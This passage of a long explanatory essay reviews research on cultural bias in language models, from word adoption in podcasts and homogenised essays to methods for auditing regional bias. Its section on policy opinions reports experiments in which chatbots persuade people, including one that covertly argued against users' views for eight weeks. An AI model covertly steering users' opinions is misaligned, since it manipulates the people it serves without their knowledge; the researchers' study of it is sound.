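None of the three explanations accounts well for the results on personal values or habits of thought. A company's choices in post-training may matter more than its nationality. That would fit the earlier finding that most labs' post-training moved models towards the developer's own region on geopolitics, as well as the large differences between models from the same country. The refusals that the Oversight Board recorded probably also reflect such choices, since two models from Google behaved in opposite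 ways. To separate the effect of country from that of company, a researcher would need to test models from several companies in each country, using the same questions in each language.

For the Mandarin speaker in Toronto, switching to a Canadian model would probably help less than adding "I live in Ontario" to the question.

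## Whether people take up what models say

People may ignore a model's answer, disagree with it or forget it by the next day. To show that an answer changed them, researchers have to compare what people say, write or believe with what they would have said, written or believed without the model. They have done this fairly well for single words and for opinions on policy, but have hardly started on values.

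### Words in podcasts

Early versions of ChatGPT used the word "delve" far more often than people do. The word soon became more common in scientific abstracts too, but this may only mean that scientists were pasting in ChatGPT's sentences. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked at speech instead, because people can't paste text into a live conversation.

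The researchers collected 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes, which in the latest version of the study run from 2017 to April 2026. They kept the 824,634 episodes (737,083 hours) in which at least two people took turns speaking and a classifier trained on human ratings judged the talk to be unscripted. To identify the words ChatGPT uses unusually often, they had OpenAI's models polish texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed, then compared the words in the two versions. "Delve" ranked at or near the top, along with words like "showcase", "boast" and "meticulous".

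Any word's popularity drifts, so a rise after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 would prove little by itself. The researchers therefore built a "synthetic control" for each word. This is a weighted mix of other words, ones that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, whose frequency had followed the same path before the release. Any gap that opens up afterwards is the estimate of ChatGPT's effect. For "delve", the gaps were:

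| Podcasts | 13–18 months after release | Last months of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| General sample | +9% | −35% |

The rise of "delve" in education podcasts could be chance (p = 0.06), and the word became slightly less common in sports podcasts. Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024, when OpenAI put a new model on its free service and people were starting to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing, but "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed above their expected levels. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly, and eight became less common, two of them clearly.

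The researchers found little sign that ChatGPT had simply learned words that were already coming into fashion. When they repeated the analysis as if it had come out on each of 28 earlier dates, they found no acceleration on average. News and new technology also change vocabulary, as the pandemic did with "vaccine", but "meticulous" has no obvious connection with AI. The rise in "delve" hardly changed when the researchers removed the channels that used the word most, so a few podcasters were not responsible for it.

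The study follows podcasts rather than individual speakers, so part of the rise could come from a change in who makes podcasts. The classifier used to filter out scripted talk is right about 90% of the time, so some scripted talk remained in the data. Speakers may also have picked up the words from colleagues or articles without ever using ChatGPT, though that would still be an indirect effect of ChatGPT.

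An experiment by the same team shows that direct contact with a chatbot can be enough for people to pick up its words. The researchers had 496 native English speakers play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", which they had assigned at random. After three minutes of arithmetic and visual puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 players had noticed a pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary.

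People copy human conversation partners to a similar degree, and this test came only minutes after the game. Preferring the word "mug" also doesn't mean adopting a view about marriage. Yakura and colleagues leave open whether more consequential associations spread in the same way. If they do, people may find them harder to drop than "delve", because a cultural assumption in an answer is less noticeable than an odd word.

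### Essays by Indians and Americans

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) ran the writing experiment that bears most directly on culture, reported in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English, one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. Of the 118 writers, 65 were randomly assigned to see suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. For the Indian writers, the first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

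Cosine similarity measures how close two texts are in meaning. It averaged 0.48 between Indian and American texts on the same topic written without suggestions and 0.54 between those written with them, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. The two groups' writing therefore became more alike, but both could have moved towards GPT-4o's own style.

To see which group's writing shifted more toward the other's, the team compared Indians who had suggestions with Americans who did not, and then did the reverse. Suggestions brought Indian texts closer to unaided American ones by 0.22 standard deviations, and American texts closer to unaided Indian ones by 0.12. The title's phrase "toward Western styles" is based largely on the difference between these two small effects.

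Part of the gap may come from how much help each group accepted. Suggestions made up 53% of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans', so the Indians' writing would probably have changed more even if the suggestions had no national slant. The significance tests also treat the pairs of texts as independent, but the 6,960 pairs in the main comparison come from only 118 writers, so the result is less certain than its tiny p-value suggests.

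Other measures give the claim some support. With suggestions, the Indians' range of vocabulary rose to match the Americans', which stayed the same. A program that guessed each writer's country from the text was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Guessing "Indian" every time would have scored 55%. The email task wasn't about food or festivals, so the suggestions seem to have mostly reduced differences in style. Corrected grammar doesn't explain the drop, because the suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

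There is much less evidence that the Indians changed their choices. Three of the 24 who wrote without suggestions wrote about Christmas, almost the same proportion as the five of 36 who had them. Thirteen of the 24 chose an Indian public figure, compared with 16 of the 36, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The suggestions seem to have had more effect on how people described Indian things. One person writing without suggestions explained that the family worships the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, while another who had them ended with "happiness and warmth".

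People wrote all these texts while they could see the suggestions. Agarwal and colleagues didn't ask anyone to write again without help, so the experiment shows that the essays changed, but not whether the writers would still write differently on their own.

### Whether different models give the same answers

A lean in any one model would matter less if different models gave people very different answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do by giving more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. When 25 models each wrote metaphors about time, most answers compared it to a river.

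In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that 0.8 seems high only because the original paper compared it with the wrong baseline, answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of about 0.1. Any two sensible replies to the same request would be more similar than that. Schaeffer's team instead used answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with at least 61% in the original study. The models therefore do converge, but less than the original comparison implied.

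Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it shows more repetition than most of the others would. When they told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of different ideas did not clearly increase.

Neither team reports a human comparison, and a group of people might be just as repetitive as the models. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers through a crowdsourcing service, but they left the responses out because they suspected that models had written most of them.

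There is some experimental evidence that AI models make what people produce less varied. Agarwal and colleagues found that AI suggestions made essays more alike within both the Indian and the American groups. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Doshi and Hauser, who found that generative AI makes individuals more creative but their collective work less diverse. Similarly, the Leeds cooks each get a new lentil recipe, but they all get the same one. To show that people's own ideas had narrowed, researchers would have to test them again after they had stopped using the model.

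### Opinions on policy

Models are very good at changing people's opinions when instructed to. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text for about 14 minutes, and rate it again. Compared with a non-political chat, a conversation with AI moved people about 14 points towards the position it argued for. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them about 8 points.

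The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Participants mostly could not tell its accurate claims from its inaccurate ones.

Most of the effect had worn off when the team contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

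Ordinary chatbot use seldom involves deliberate persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied conditions closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

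The two studies are compatible, because a model can be persuasive in a conversation about tax and still have little influence on people who mostly ask it about recipes and spreadsheets. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly finds no real-world sign of the large effects that researchers get in studies.

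A cultural default resembles the covert condition more than the open one, since it turns up in answers to people who wanted something else. Two differences could make a default more powerful. The covert chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, so many of its effects would cancel out across a population, whereas a default pushes everyone in the same direction. A default also appears every time the subject does, often with no argument that anyone could reject, as when a wedding plan includes bridesmaids without giving a reason.

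People may also resist a model less than they would resist a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a human. Those who knew it was AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine. Few people have strong views about when to exercise, so the result may not extend to views on religion or family.

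### The feedback loop

Developers train new models partly on text from the web. Some of that text now comes from older models, and some from people who have picked up those models' habits. A default could pass to the next model by either route and become stronger with each generation.

The earlier toy case of three wedding customs shows how this might work. The first custom appears in 60% of human texts, but a model answering at a temperature of 0.5 gives it 81% of the time. If developers trained the next model only on those answers, its figure would be 97%, and the one after that would reach 99.9%. Now suppose that half of each new training set is still human text:

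next training share = ½ × share in human text + ½ × share in the last model's answers

The first custom's share of the answers then rises from 81% to 91%, then to 95%, and settles at 96%. The other customs survive because the human text stays the same and still includes them. But if people's own writing also drifts towards the models' answers, even slowly, the first custom eventually replaces the others completely. These results depend on the low temperature. At a temperature of 1, the shares would on average stay where they started.

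Researchers call a severe loss of variety over successive models "model collapse". Jiang and colleagues cite Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who argue that developers can prevent it by adding synthetic text to the real data instead of replacing it. Yakura and colleagues answer that human language is no longer an independent source of data, because people now use words they picked up from the models.

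Their podcast data measure one link in this loop, from a model to people's unaided speech. They simulate the spread from person to person, using a social network in which one source always uses the same word. When that source is connected to many people, as a chatbot is, its word spreads much further than an ordinary speaker's and reaches people who have never had contact with the source. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) also describes models as products of culture that in turn influence it, but only as theory, without data.

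The work described here doesn't show that people's changed language carries over into later models. OpenAI's later models used "delve" less, and in time podcasters did too. A company can remove a habit that its models would otherwise pick up from the web, at least when the habit is well known enough to embarrass the company. None of these studies tests whether cultural defaults grow as models influence people and people's writing trains later models. To test that, researchers would have to train successive models with and without text generated by older models and count the defaults in each.

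### What would show a lasting change in values

A convincing study would ask large samples of people in several countries World Values Survey questions. It would then randomly give some of them a model with its usual defaults and others a version that prompts them to describe their circumstances first. The researchers would state in advance which answers they expected to change and in which direction, and they would repeat the questions for several years, including after some participants had stopped using the model. Without random assignment, they could not easily separate the model's effect from the reasons some people use one more than others.

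The samples would have to be very large. If the true effect were as small as the 0.034 standard deviations in the eight-week experiment, an 80% chance of detecting it would require

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.034² ≈ 13,600

people in each group, though taking account of each person's earlier answers would reduce the number. People also talk to one another, so a default could spread from one group to the other and hide the difference between them. Assigning whole towns or schools to each version would limit this, but it would take even more participants.

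No published study seems to have done anything like this. The eight-week experiment randomly assigned participants but measured their views on just one economic policy. Hackenburg and colleagues waited longer, but they measured how much of a single conversation's effect remained. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, twice about a year apart. It measured their well-being, not their values, and only 439 of the original 1,182 people returned. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) is the closest in subject, but a brief conversation is very different from years of everyday advice.

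Future rounds of the World Values Survey may well show that values have shifted in countries where many people use these models. But values were already shifting before ChatGPT, so a national trend alone could not show that models were the cause.

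## How an audit for regional and cultural bias works and where it goes wrong

Anyone with an internet connection can test a model's answers in an afternoon, while finding out whether the model has changed anyone's values would take years. Suppose an auditor asks an assistant open questions about weddings, in English and without naming a country, and collects 100 answers. Forty describe American weddings, ten describe Indian ones, and the other fifty cover many other countries. The auditor still can't tell from these counts whether the assistant is biased. The conclusion depends on what an unbiased assistant would have answered, how independent the 100 answers are, and several other choices the auditor made before asking the questions.

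### What to compare the answers with

The auditor first has to define "bias". If it means factual error, the 100 answers may contain none, since a description of a Texan wedding can be perfectly accurate. If it means an unstated default, the auditor should count only the answers that assume American customs without mentioning America. If it means that some countries come up too often, the auditor needs a reference, which is the set of shares that a fair assistant would have produced. The table compares three references. (The user shares are invented.)

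| Reference | Expected for the United States | Expected for India | Verdict on 40 American and 10 Indian answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for 195 countries | 0.5 | 0.5 | Both far too common |
| Share of world population | 4 | 18 | United States ten times too common, India too rare |
| Share of the product's users | 45 | 12 | Both about right |

The same ten answers make India over-represented, under-represented or neither. Population is a reasonable reference for an assistant that writes examples for a geography textbook. Equal shares are mainly useful for spotting countries that never appear. User shares sound fairest for a commercial product, but an assistant can match them and still serve most people badly. If it can't tell who is asking, the chance that a user is American and gets an American wedding, or is Indian and gets an Indian one, is

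(0.45 × 0.40) + (0.12 × 0.10) = 0.19

and users from everywhere else add very little to that. For law, medicine and other practical matters, the best reference is therefore the user's own situation. A tenant in Leeds needs English law, however few of the product's users live there.

Questions about values have no answer key, so auditors usually compare a model's answers with people's survey answers. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models gave nearly the same answers for every country, close to the middle of almost every scale. A country whose average lies near the middle will then look well represented, even if the model has learned nothing about it. The result also depends on how auditors measure the distance between a model's answers and a population's. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, found only a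 weak correlation between two common measures, so a model can look close to a population on one and far from it on the other.

*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) rejects survey statistics altogether as a way to assess cultural alignment. Auditors can instead use a panel of local people, who can judge things that no survey asks about, such as whether a wedding speech would offend the guests. But five people from Mumbai can't represent India, so auditors should report who sat on the panel and where they disagreed.

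### How much 100 answers can show

A different set of 100 answers would not have contained exactly 40 American weddings. If the answers are independent, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 100) ≈ 0.10

or about 10 percentage points either way, so the assistant's true rate probably lies between 30% and 50%. For India the margin is about 6 points, giving a range of 4% to 16%. India's 18% share of world population lies just outside that range, so the auditor might report that the assistant under-represents India.

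The answers are probably not independent, though. Suppose the auditor wrote ten questions and then paraphrased each one ten ways. "Where should we hold our wedding?" and "What's a good place to get married?" are really the same question. If one gets an American answer the other probably will too, so the second answer adds little information. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

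design effect = 1 + ρ × (answers per question − 1)

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly answers to the same question resemble one another. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5, and the 100 answers are worth about 18 independent ones. The margin for the United States grows to about 23 points and the margin for India to about 14. The auditor can still say that American weddings come up more often than America's population would justify, but can no longer say that Indian ones come up too rarely.

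In real audits the loss can be far greater. For *GYROval* (2026), Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues ran 225 short scenarios 30 times each on most of their models, giving 6,750 answers per model. At temperature 0 the models nearly always repeated themselves, so a typical model's answers carried only about as much information as 227 independent ones. Treating them all as independent would have made the margins of error about 5.5 times too small. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for analysing such tests, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) as finding that correct standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones.

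*MAKIEVAL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found an extreme case when it asked models for short texts about people reading their favourite book. When the person was American, the answers named *To Kill a Mockingbird* 499 times out of 500. This is overwhelming evidence about how models answer that one prompt, but it doesn't show how they would answer a prompt on another topic, such as what Americans eat.

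Adding questions is usually better than adding repeats. Didenko and colleagues cite a study in which going from one repeat to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. They also cite a rule of thumb that the standard corrections need about 50 separate groups of answers, so ten wedding questions are too few. Paraphrases are still useful for checking whether the wording produced the result, and repeats for seeing how an assistant's answers to one question vary. The auditor can average the answers to each question, then calculate the margin of error from the differences between those averages.

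### Whether to name a country, and in which language

An audit needs some prompts that leave the country out, to show the model's default, and others that name a country, to test what information the model can give about it. A model can do well on one kind and badly on the other. Zhao and colleagues used three versions: one with no country, one about "a person from Spain", and one about "Juan", with the first name as the only clue. With one of the Llama models, the details were less specific to the country when the prompt gave only a name than when it stated the country. A test that always names the country may therefore overstate how well a model serves people who only hint at their country.

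Naming a country can also narrow the answers. Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, asked Gemini 3 Flash to complete sentences such as "Death is like ..." while avoiding clichés, 20 times for each of five countries and 20 times with no country. For India, 17 of the 20 answers used the same image of a clay pot that shatters and releases the air inside. The image isn't wrong, since it comes from Hindu philosophy, but it left little room for others. With no country named, the metaphors for death were closer to the American ones than to the Chinese, Indian or Brazilian ones. For success they were closer to the Japanese ones than to the American ones, and for family there was no clear difference. An auditor who tested only death would therefore have reported a Western default that the other two topics don't show.

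Naming a country in the prompt may also move a model's answer in the right direction without making it correct. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), models suggested slightly smaller restaurant tips when the prompt mentioned Japan, although the Japanese consider it rude to tip at all. An auditor who measured only the direction of the change would have counted this as a success.

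An English-only audit leaves out most of the world's users. It can also be unfair to models built for other languages. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested AceGPT only in English, although its developers trained it for Arabic. Adding languages creates other problems. Zhao and colleagues found that a Qwen model replied in Chinese to prompts in other languages up to 80% of the time, and they had to add an instruction to stop it. They also dropped Hausa and Yoruba because the open-weight models' text in those languages often had nothing to do with the prompt. That made sense for their scores, which count dishes and books, but it excluded the people whom the models served worst. An auditor who drops a language for this reason should report the models' failure as a finding.

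### Forced choices and the FAZE score

Open answers take time to read, so many auditors make the model choose from a list. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models*, the study that asked whether to interview a candidate from India or from the UK, turns such choices into a score called FAZE (Framework for Analysing Zonal Evaluation):

FAZE score = 10 × (prompts − "unknown" answers) / prompts

An answer counts as "unknown" if the model declines to choose or says the options are equally good. The ten models' scores ranged from 2.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 9.5 for GPT-3.5.

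The score ignores which region the model chose, so a model that picks the richer country in 45 of 90 choices gets the same 9.0 as one that picks it in 80. The study also gave each prompt to each model only once, so a preference for whichever option came first could be mistaken for a preference between countries. This risk is serious. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 chose the option in one position up to 92% of the time.

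Each model gave one answer to each of 100 prompts, so a score of 2.5 has a margin of error of nearly 0.9. The four best models scored between 2.5 and 3.2, so they may not really differ. The researchers classified the answers themselves and reported no measure of how often they agreed. Only two of the five prompts they print present the options as equal, although they describe the prompts as neutral. The sample prompts also require a one-word answer, which makes it awkward to reply "it depends". FAZE is a reasonable quick check for baseless choices, but it doesn't measure which regions a model favours. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier.

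A neutral option can make an apparent bias disappear. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) re-examined an earlier claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The model ranked some countries above others when it had to choose between lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but when they added a "no preference" option, it chose that option every time. Kerche and colleagues' twenty million forced choices between places have the same weakness. Still, forced answers can matter in practice, because a recruiter who tells a model to rank two candidates doesn't offer it a neutral option either. An audit should use the format that the product's users will use, and also report results from the other format if they differ.

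### Who reads the answers

A person or a program has to decide which country each open answer is about. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini pick out the dishes, books and songs in each text, then looked them up in Wikidata, a public database that often records a country of origin. This works for Peking duck but less well for the defaults that matter most, because an answer that assumes an American setting may contain nothing that a database lists as American. If half of the 40 American wedding answers were like this and the program missed half of those, it would count only 30 answers as American.

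Human readers can also miss assumptions that are familiar to them. An American might not notice that "get a licence from the county clerk" is local advice, while a reader in Lagos would. At least two people from different countries should therefore read a sample of the answers, without knowing which model wrote them or which country the prompt named. The auditor should publish how often these readers agreed. The 840-reply audit of personal advice had no human readers.

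### The model, the product and the date

Most auditors send their questions through an API, the connection that programmers use to reach a model directly. Ordinary users see a product with its own standing instructions, filters and memory, which can behave very differently. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT-4o referred troubled users to help 40 times as often in the chat window as through the API. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far models endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim, and Grok 4.1 Fast gave the claim a steady 75 through the API but close to zero on the web. The gap was smaller for other models and not always in the same direction, so auditors can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount.

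These studies were about delusions and pseudoscience, but *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) states the more general conclusion in its title. Cultural defaults may well differ more between the API and the chatbot than most behaviour does, since a product may have access to the user's location or to an earlier chat about Leeds. An auditor who wants to know what people receive should open new accounts in several countries and use the product as people there would. They should also test the API, and a base model where available, if they want to know where a default comes from.

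Results also go out of date. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* records that Grok's web version changed after an unannounced update, and again with a new model. Nguyen and Ahmad give the dates when they collected their main results, which every audit should do. Models with different names can also turn out to be the same. Didenko and colleagues tested 20 models, but Alice AI and YandexGPT gave identical answers to all 214 scenarios that both could answer, so there were really only 19.

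### Results that change with the format

Khan and colleagues argue more broadly that survey scores may depend more on the test than on the model. They put 180 survey questions to five leading models and changed only the order of the answer options, or whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between 15 countries' human answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. An auditor could therefore make a model's answers resemble those of a different country by reversing the order of the options.

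The researchers found similar effects in a more realistic task. They had GPT-4o rewrite job application letters in pairs of opposite styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and measured which style the five models preferred. They varied whether the models compared two letters or rated each alone, whether the models gave reasons first, how many points the scale had, and whether the models played a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach. They tested each of these four changes on six cultural dimensions, and preferences changed significantly in 13 of the 24 cases (p < 0.01). Giving reasons first strongly affected the preference for long-term over short-term thinking but had almost no effect on attitudes to hierarchy.

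Some of these changes are less trivial than the study suggests, since an employer and a career coach may well want different things from a letter. People's answers also depend on the order of the options, and the study didn't test people on both formats, so it can't show that models are less consistent than people. Meyer and colleagues, whose work Didenko and colleagues summarise, provide stronger evidence that they are. People who agree with a statement usually disagree with its opposite, and in human samples the correlation between the two kinds of item ranged from −0.69 to −0.82. Across 56 models it ranged from +0.61 to +0.81, meaning that a model that agreed with a statement tended to agree with its opposite too.

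Khan and colleagues also tested whether a few cultural dimensions predict the rest. Grouping countries by one or two dimensions gave results close to random guessing, but the same was true of human data, so this shows a limit of small questionnaires rather than a fault in models. They also prompted models to answer as people from particular countries. The models' answers were about six times as far from human answers as human answers were from one another. With prompts optimised by a program, they were about twice as far. If the human figures are national averages, part of this gap comes from the comparison itself, because national averages are closer to one another than a single respondent's answers are to any of them.

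Nguyen and Ahmad tried to measure how much of a survey result is noise. They gave 12 models the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map, in 30 versions that differed in tone and phrasing, and calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeats + variation between prompts) / variation between models

for each model and question. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases. A friendlier or more combative tone moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, a shift comparable to the distance between some countries.

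A high ratio doesn't undermine the finding of a Western lean. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map landed in its self-expression half. A high ratio means that the test can't reliably tell one model from another, but it could still tell the models from Jordanians. The ratio's denominator is the difference between models, so if every model gave the same liberal answer, the denominator would be zero and the ratio would be infinite or undefined, however far that answer was from Jordan's. Adding the two kinds of noise is also the strictest way to combine them. If they are 0.5 and 0.8 and the difference between models is 1, adding them gives a ratio of 1.3, but treating them as independent gives √(0.5² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.94, which would pass.

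Refusals cause a different kind of error. Llama 3.1 8B did not answer any version of the questions about homosexuality and abortion. A program that found no variation in its answers would rate the model perfectly stable. Nguyen and Ahmad left these cases out, but the questions that models refuse tend to be those that best separate cultures. The auditor should therefore also report how many answers are missing and on which subjects.

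### Whether better tests would solve this

Khan and colleagues write that cultural tests face "fundamental limitations", but don't claim to have shown that they are "fundamentally invalid". They recommend that researchers register their methods and predictions in advance, so that they can't choose the format that gives the most striking result. They also recommend that someone deliberately try to overturn the findings. Libovický suggests letting the model reason before it answers, collecting dozens of samples and using several measures. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a procedure for testing and refining prompts until small changes in wording matter less. Nguyen and Ahmad warn against rewording a survey for convenience. They had changed "How important is God" to a question about "the role of God" because one model refused to answer the original, and the new version became the least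 reliable of the ten questions. Restoring the original wording lowered its typical noise ratio from 1.45 to 0.95.

Didenko and colleagues make the most ambitious attempt to deal with unstable scores. They accept that scores change and test whether the models' ranking stays the same. Their scenarios combine seven subjects, four roles and eight aspects of values, and each scenario offers two legitimate courses of action. Models chose the more secular or self-determined option 80% of the time when judging somebody else's behaviour, but only 57% of the time when acting on a user's behalf. Even so, the rankings agreed across roles, subjects, languages and temperatures more than chance would explain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role. Rankings in the middle were much less stable, and one model moved from 19th to 4th.

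Stable rankings are useful for comparing products, but the order of the answer options could seriously distort these. In 92% of the scenarios that the researchers could classify, the option they were counting came second, and they never reversed the order in the main test. A model that tended to pick the second option would score as secular and independent-minded in every role and language. The researchers acknowledge the problem and plan a test with the order reversed. They didn't test paraphrases either, though they cite work on other benchmarks in which rewording a prompt sometimes reversed the ranking of models. They also have no human answers for comparison, so they can't tell from the scores which population a model resembles.

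Auditors can also respond by replacing questionnaires with realistic tasks and observing what models do. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), scores on a values questionnaire varied by 9.3% when the prompt changed, compared with 2.5% for decisions in scenarios. In the everyday tasks that included restaurant tipping, paraphrasing usually changed nothing, but reordering the multiple-choice options changed the choices of all six models. Still, the models' answers were unlike people's in every order tested.

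Realistic tasks don't remove the problem, as the application letters showed. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) collected more than 1.2 million decisions from five models and found that the models' preferences shifted substantially with the task, such as writing a news article or a video script. The better argument for realistic tasks is that questionnaires predict behaviour poorly. Didenko and colleagues cite a study in which models' questionnaire answers had almost no correlation (0.04) with how they completed stories about similar situations, though it covered only 14 models. If preferences depend on the task, an auditor should test the task that people will use the model for and draw conclusions only about that task.

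### Treating culture as a list of facts

Anthropologists object to how benchmarks treat culture, a problem that better statistics can't fix. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* examines 20 benchmarks (its table has 21 rows) and finds that most treat culture as facts to recall or attitudes to match. Few look at how people use culture in a particular situation. By the table's count, at least 19 draw on sources such as Reddit or Wikipedia, whose contributors are mostly Western, urban and male. Sixteen use a few annotators to represent a whole group. Only six equate countries with cultures, though this is perhaps the best-known complaint.

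The counts are only rough. The researchers picked the benchmarks by hand and don't claim the selection is representative, and one entry, CoCo-LM, is a method for training models, not a benchmark. The text also criticises two benchmarks for ignoring context, but the table marks them as free of that fault. The argument about disagreement doesn't depend on the counts, though. Six of the benchmarks treat the majority's view as the correct answer. If 60% of annotators think a guest should refuse a second helping and 40% think the guest should accept, a model that agrees with the 40% is marked wrong. The paper recommends recording such disagreements and letting a question have several right answers.

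Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) go further in *Culture is Not Trivia* and question where the "facts" come from. Some researchers collect them by searching the web for statements about what a group does. For example, Midwestern Americans say "pop" for a fizzy drink, and a listener can tell from the word where the speaker may come from. Once people start remarking on this, the remark becomes a piece of culture too, and it can outlive the habit. A program that collects such remarks records what people say about Midwesterners, which may no longer match how Midwesterners speak. Zhou and colleagues conclude that datasets built this way can only contain stereotypes.

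That is too strong if "stereotype" means something false, since many Midwesterners really do say "pop" and some of the remarks come from Midwesterners themselves. Zhou and colleagues use the word as linguists do, for habits that people notice and talk about. In that sense the argument identifies a real gap, because the method misses what people do without remarking on it, including many cultural defaults. Americans rarely write that they get marriage licences from a county clerk, so a quiz built from remarks about American culture would probably leave this out.

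They also argue that culture is something people do with one another. In one example, a Latina student addresses a rival in Spanish, and the rival tells her not to because her Spanish isn't good enough. The exchange is partly a contest over who counts as Mexican, and no one could predict it from a list of facts about Mexicans. The same person can also belong to different groups in different conversations, which is hard to capture in a fixed test.

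Zhou and colleagues suggest a smaller goal for audits, which they call localisation. Developers have long adapted software to local languages without a settled theory of language, and they could adapt an assistant to a particular use and audience in the same way. For a health chatbot, how much medicine the users know may matter more than their nationality. For a shopping agent, the test might be whether it buys food that breaks the user's religious rules. An auditor can check that without defining culture, as long as the report doesn't present the result as a score for cultural understanding in general.

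### Auditing a model as a cultural technology

An auditor who thinks of a model as a neutral inference engine will mainly look for mistakes. If Farrell and colleagues are right that it is closer to a lossy summary of human records, the auditor should also look for what the summary assumes. Suppose that 5% of an assistant's answers about rental deposits are wrong when tenants in Britain say where they live, and that 70% describe American law when they don't. If 60% of British tenants leave the country out, the share who get unsuitable advice is

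(0.60 × 0.70) + (0.40 × 0.05) = 0.44

An audit that named the country in every question and counted only errors would have reported 5%. To catch the rest, the auditor should ask each question with and without the country. When the country is left out, the auditor should record whether the assistant asked which country was meant, covered several, stated its assumption or picked one without saying so.

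Farrell and Shalizi's question about what a coarse-graining discards suggests another test. The auditor asks local people for pairs of situations that they would treat differently, then checks whether the assistant's advice differs too. In India, for example, different laws apply to a marriage between two Hindus and a marriage between two Muslims. This test doesn't require a ranking of countries or a survey. Like the Chicago wheat farmers, users may be worse off because of where a category begins and ends, even if every answer within it is consistent.

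Treating large AI models as cultural and social technologies also suggests auditing the deployed system, since people use the combined product of data, annotators, standing instructions and filters. In the WORLDVIEW tests of image generators, hidden rewriting of prompts caused part of the cliché in the images. Testing the product first and then its parts shows both what users receive and which part to change.

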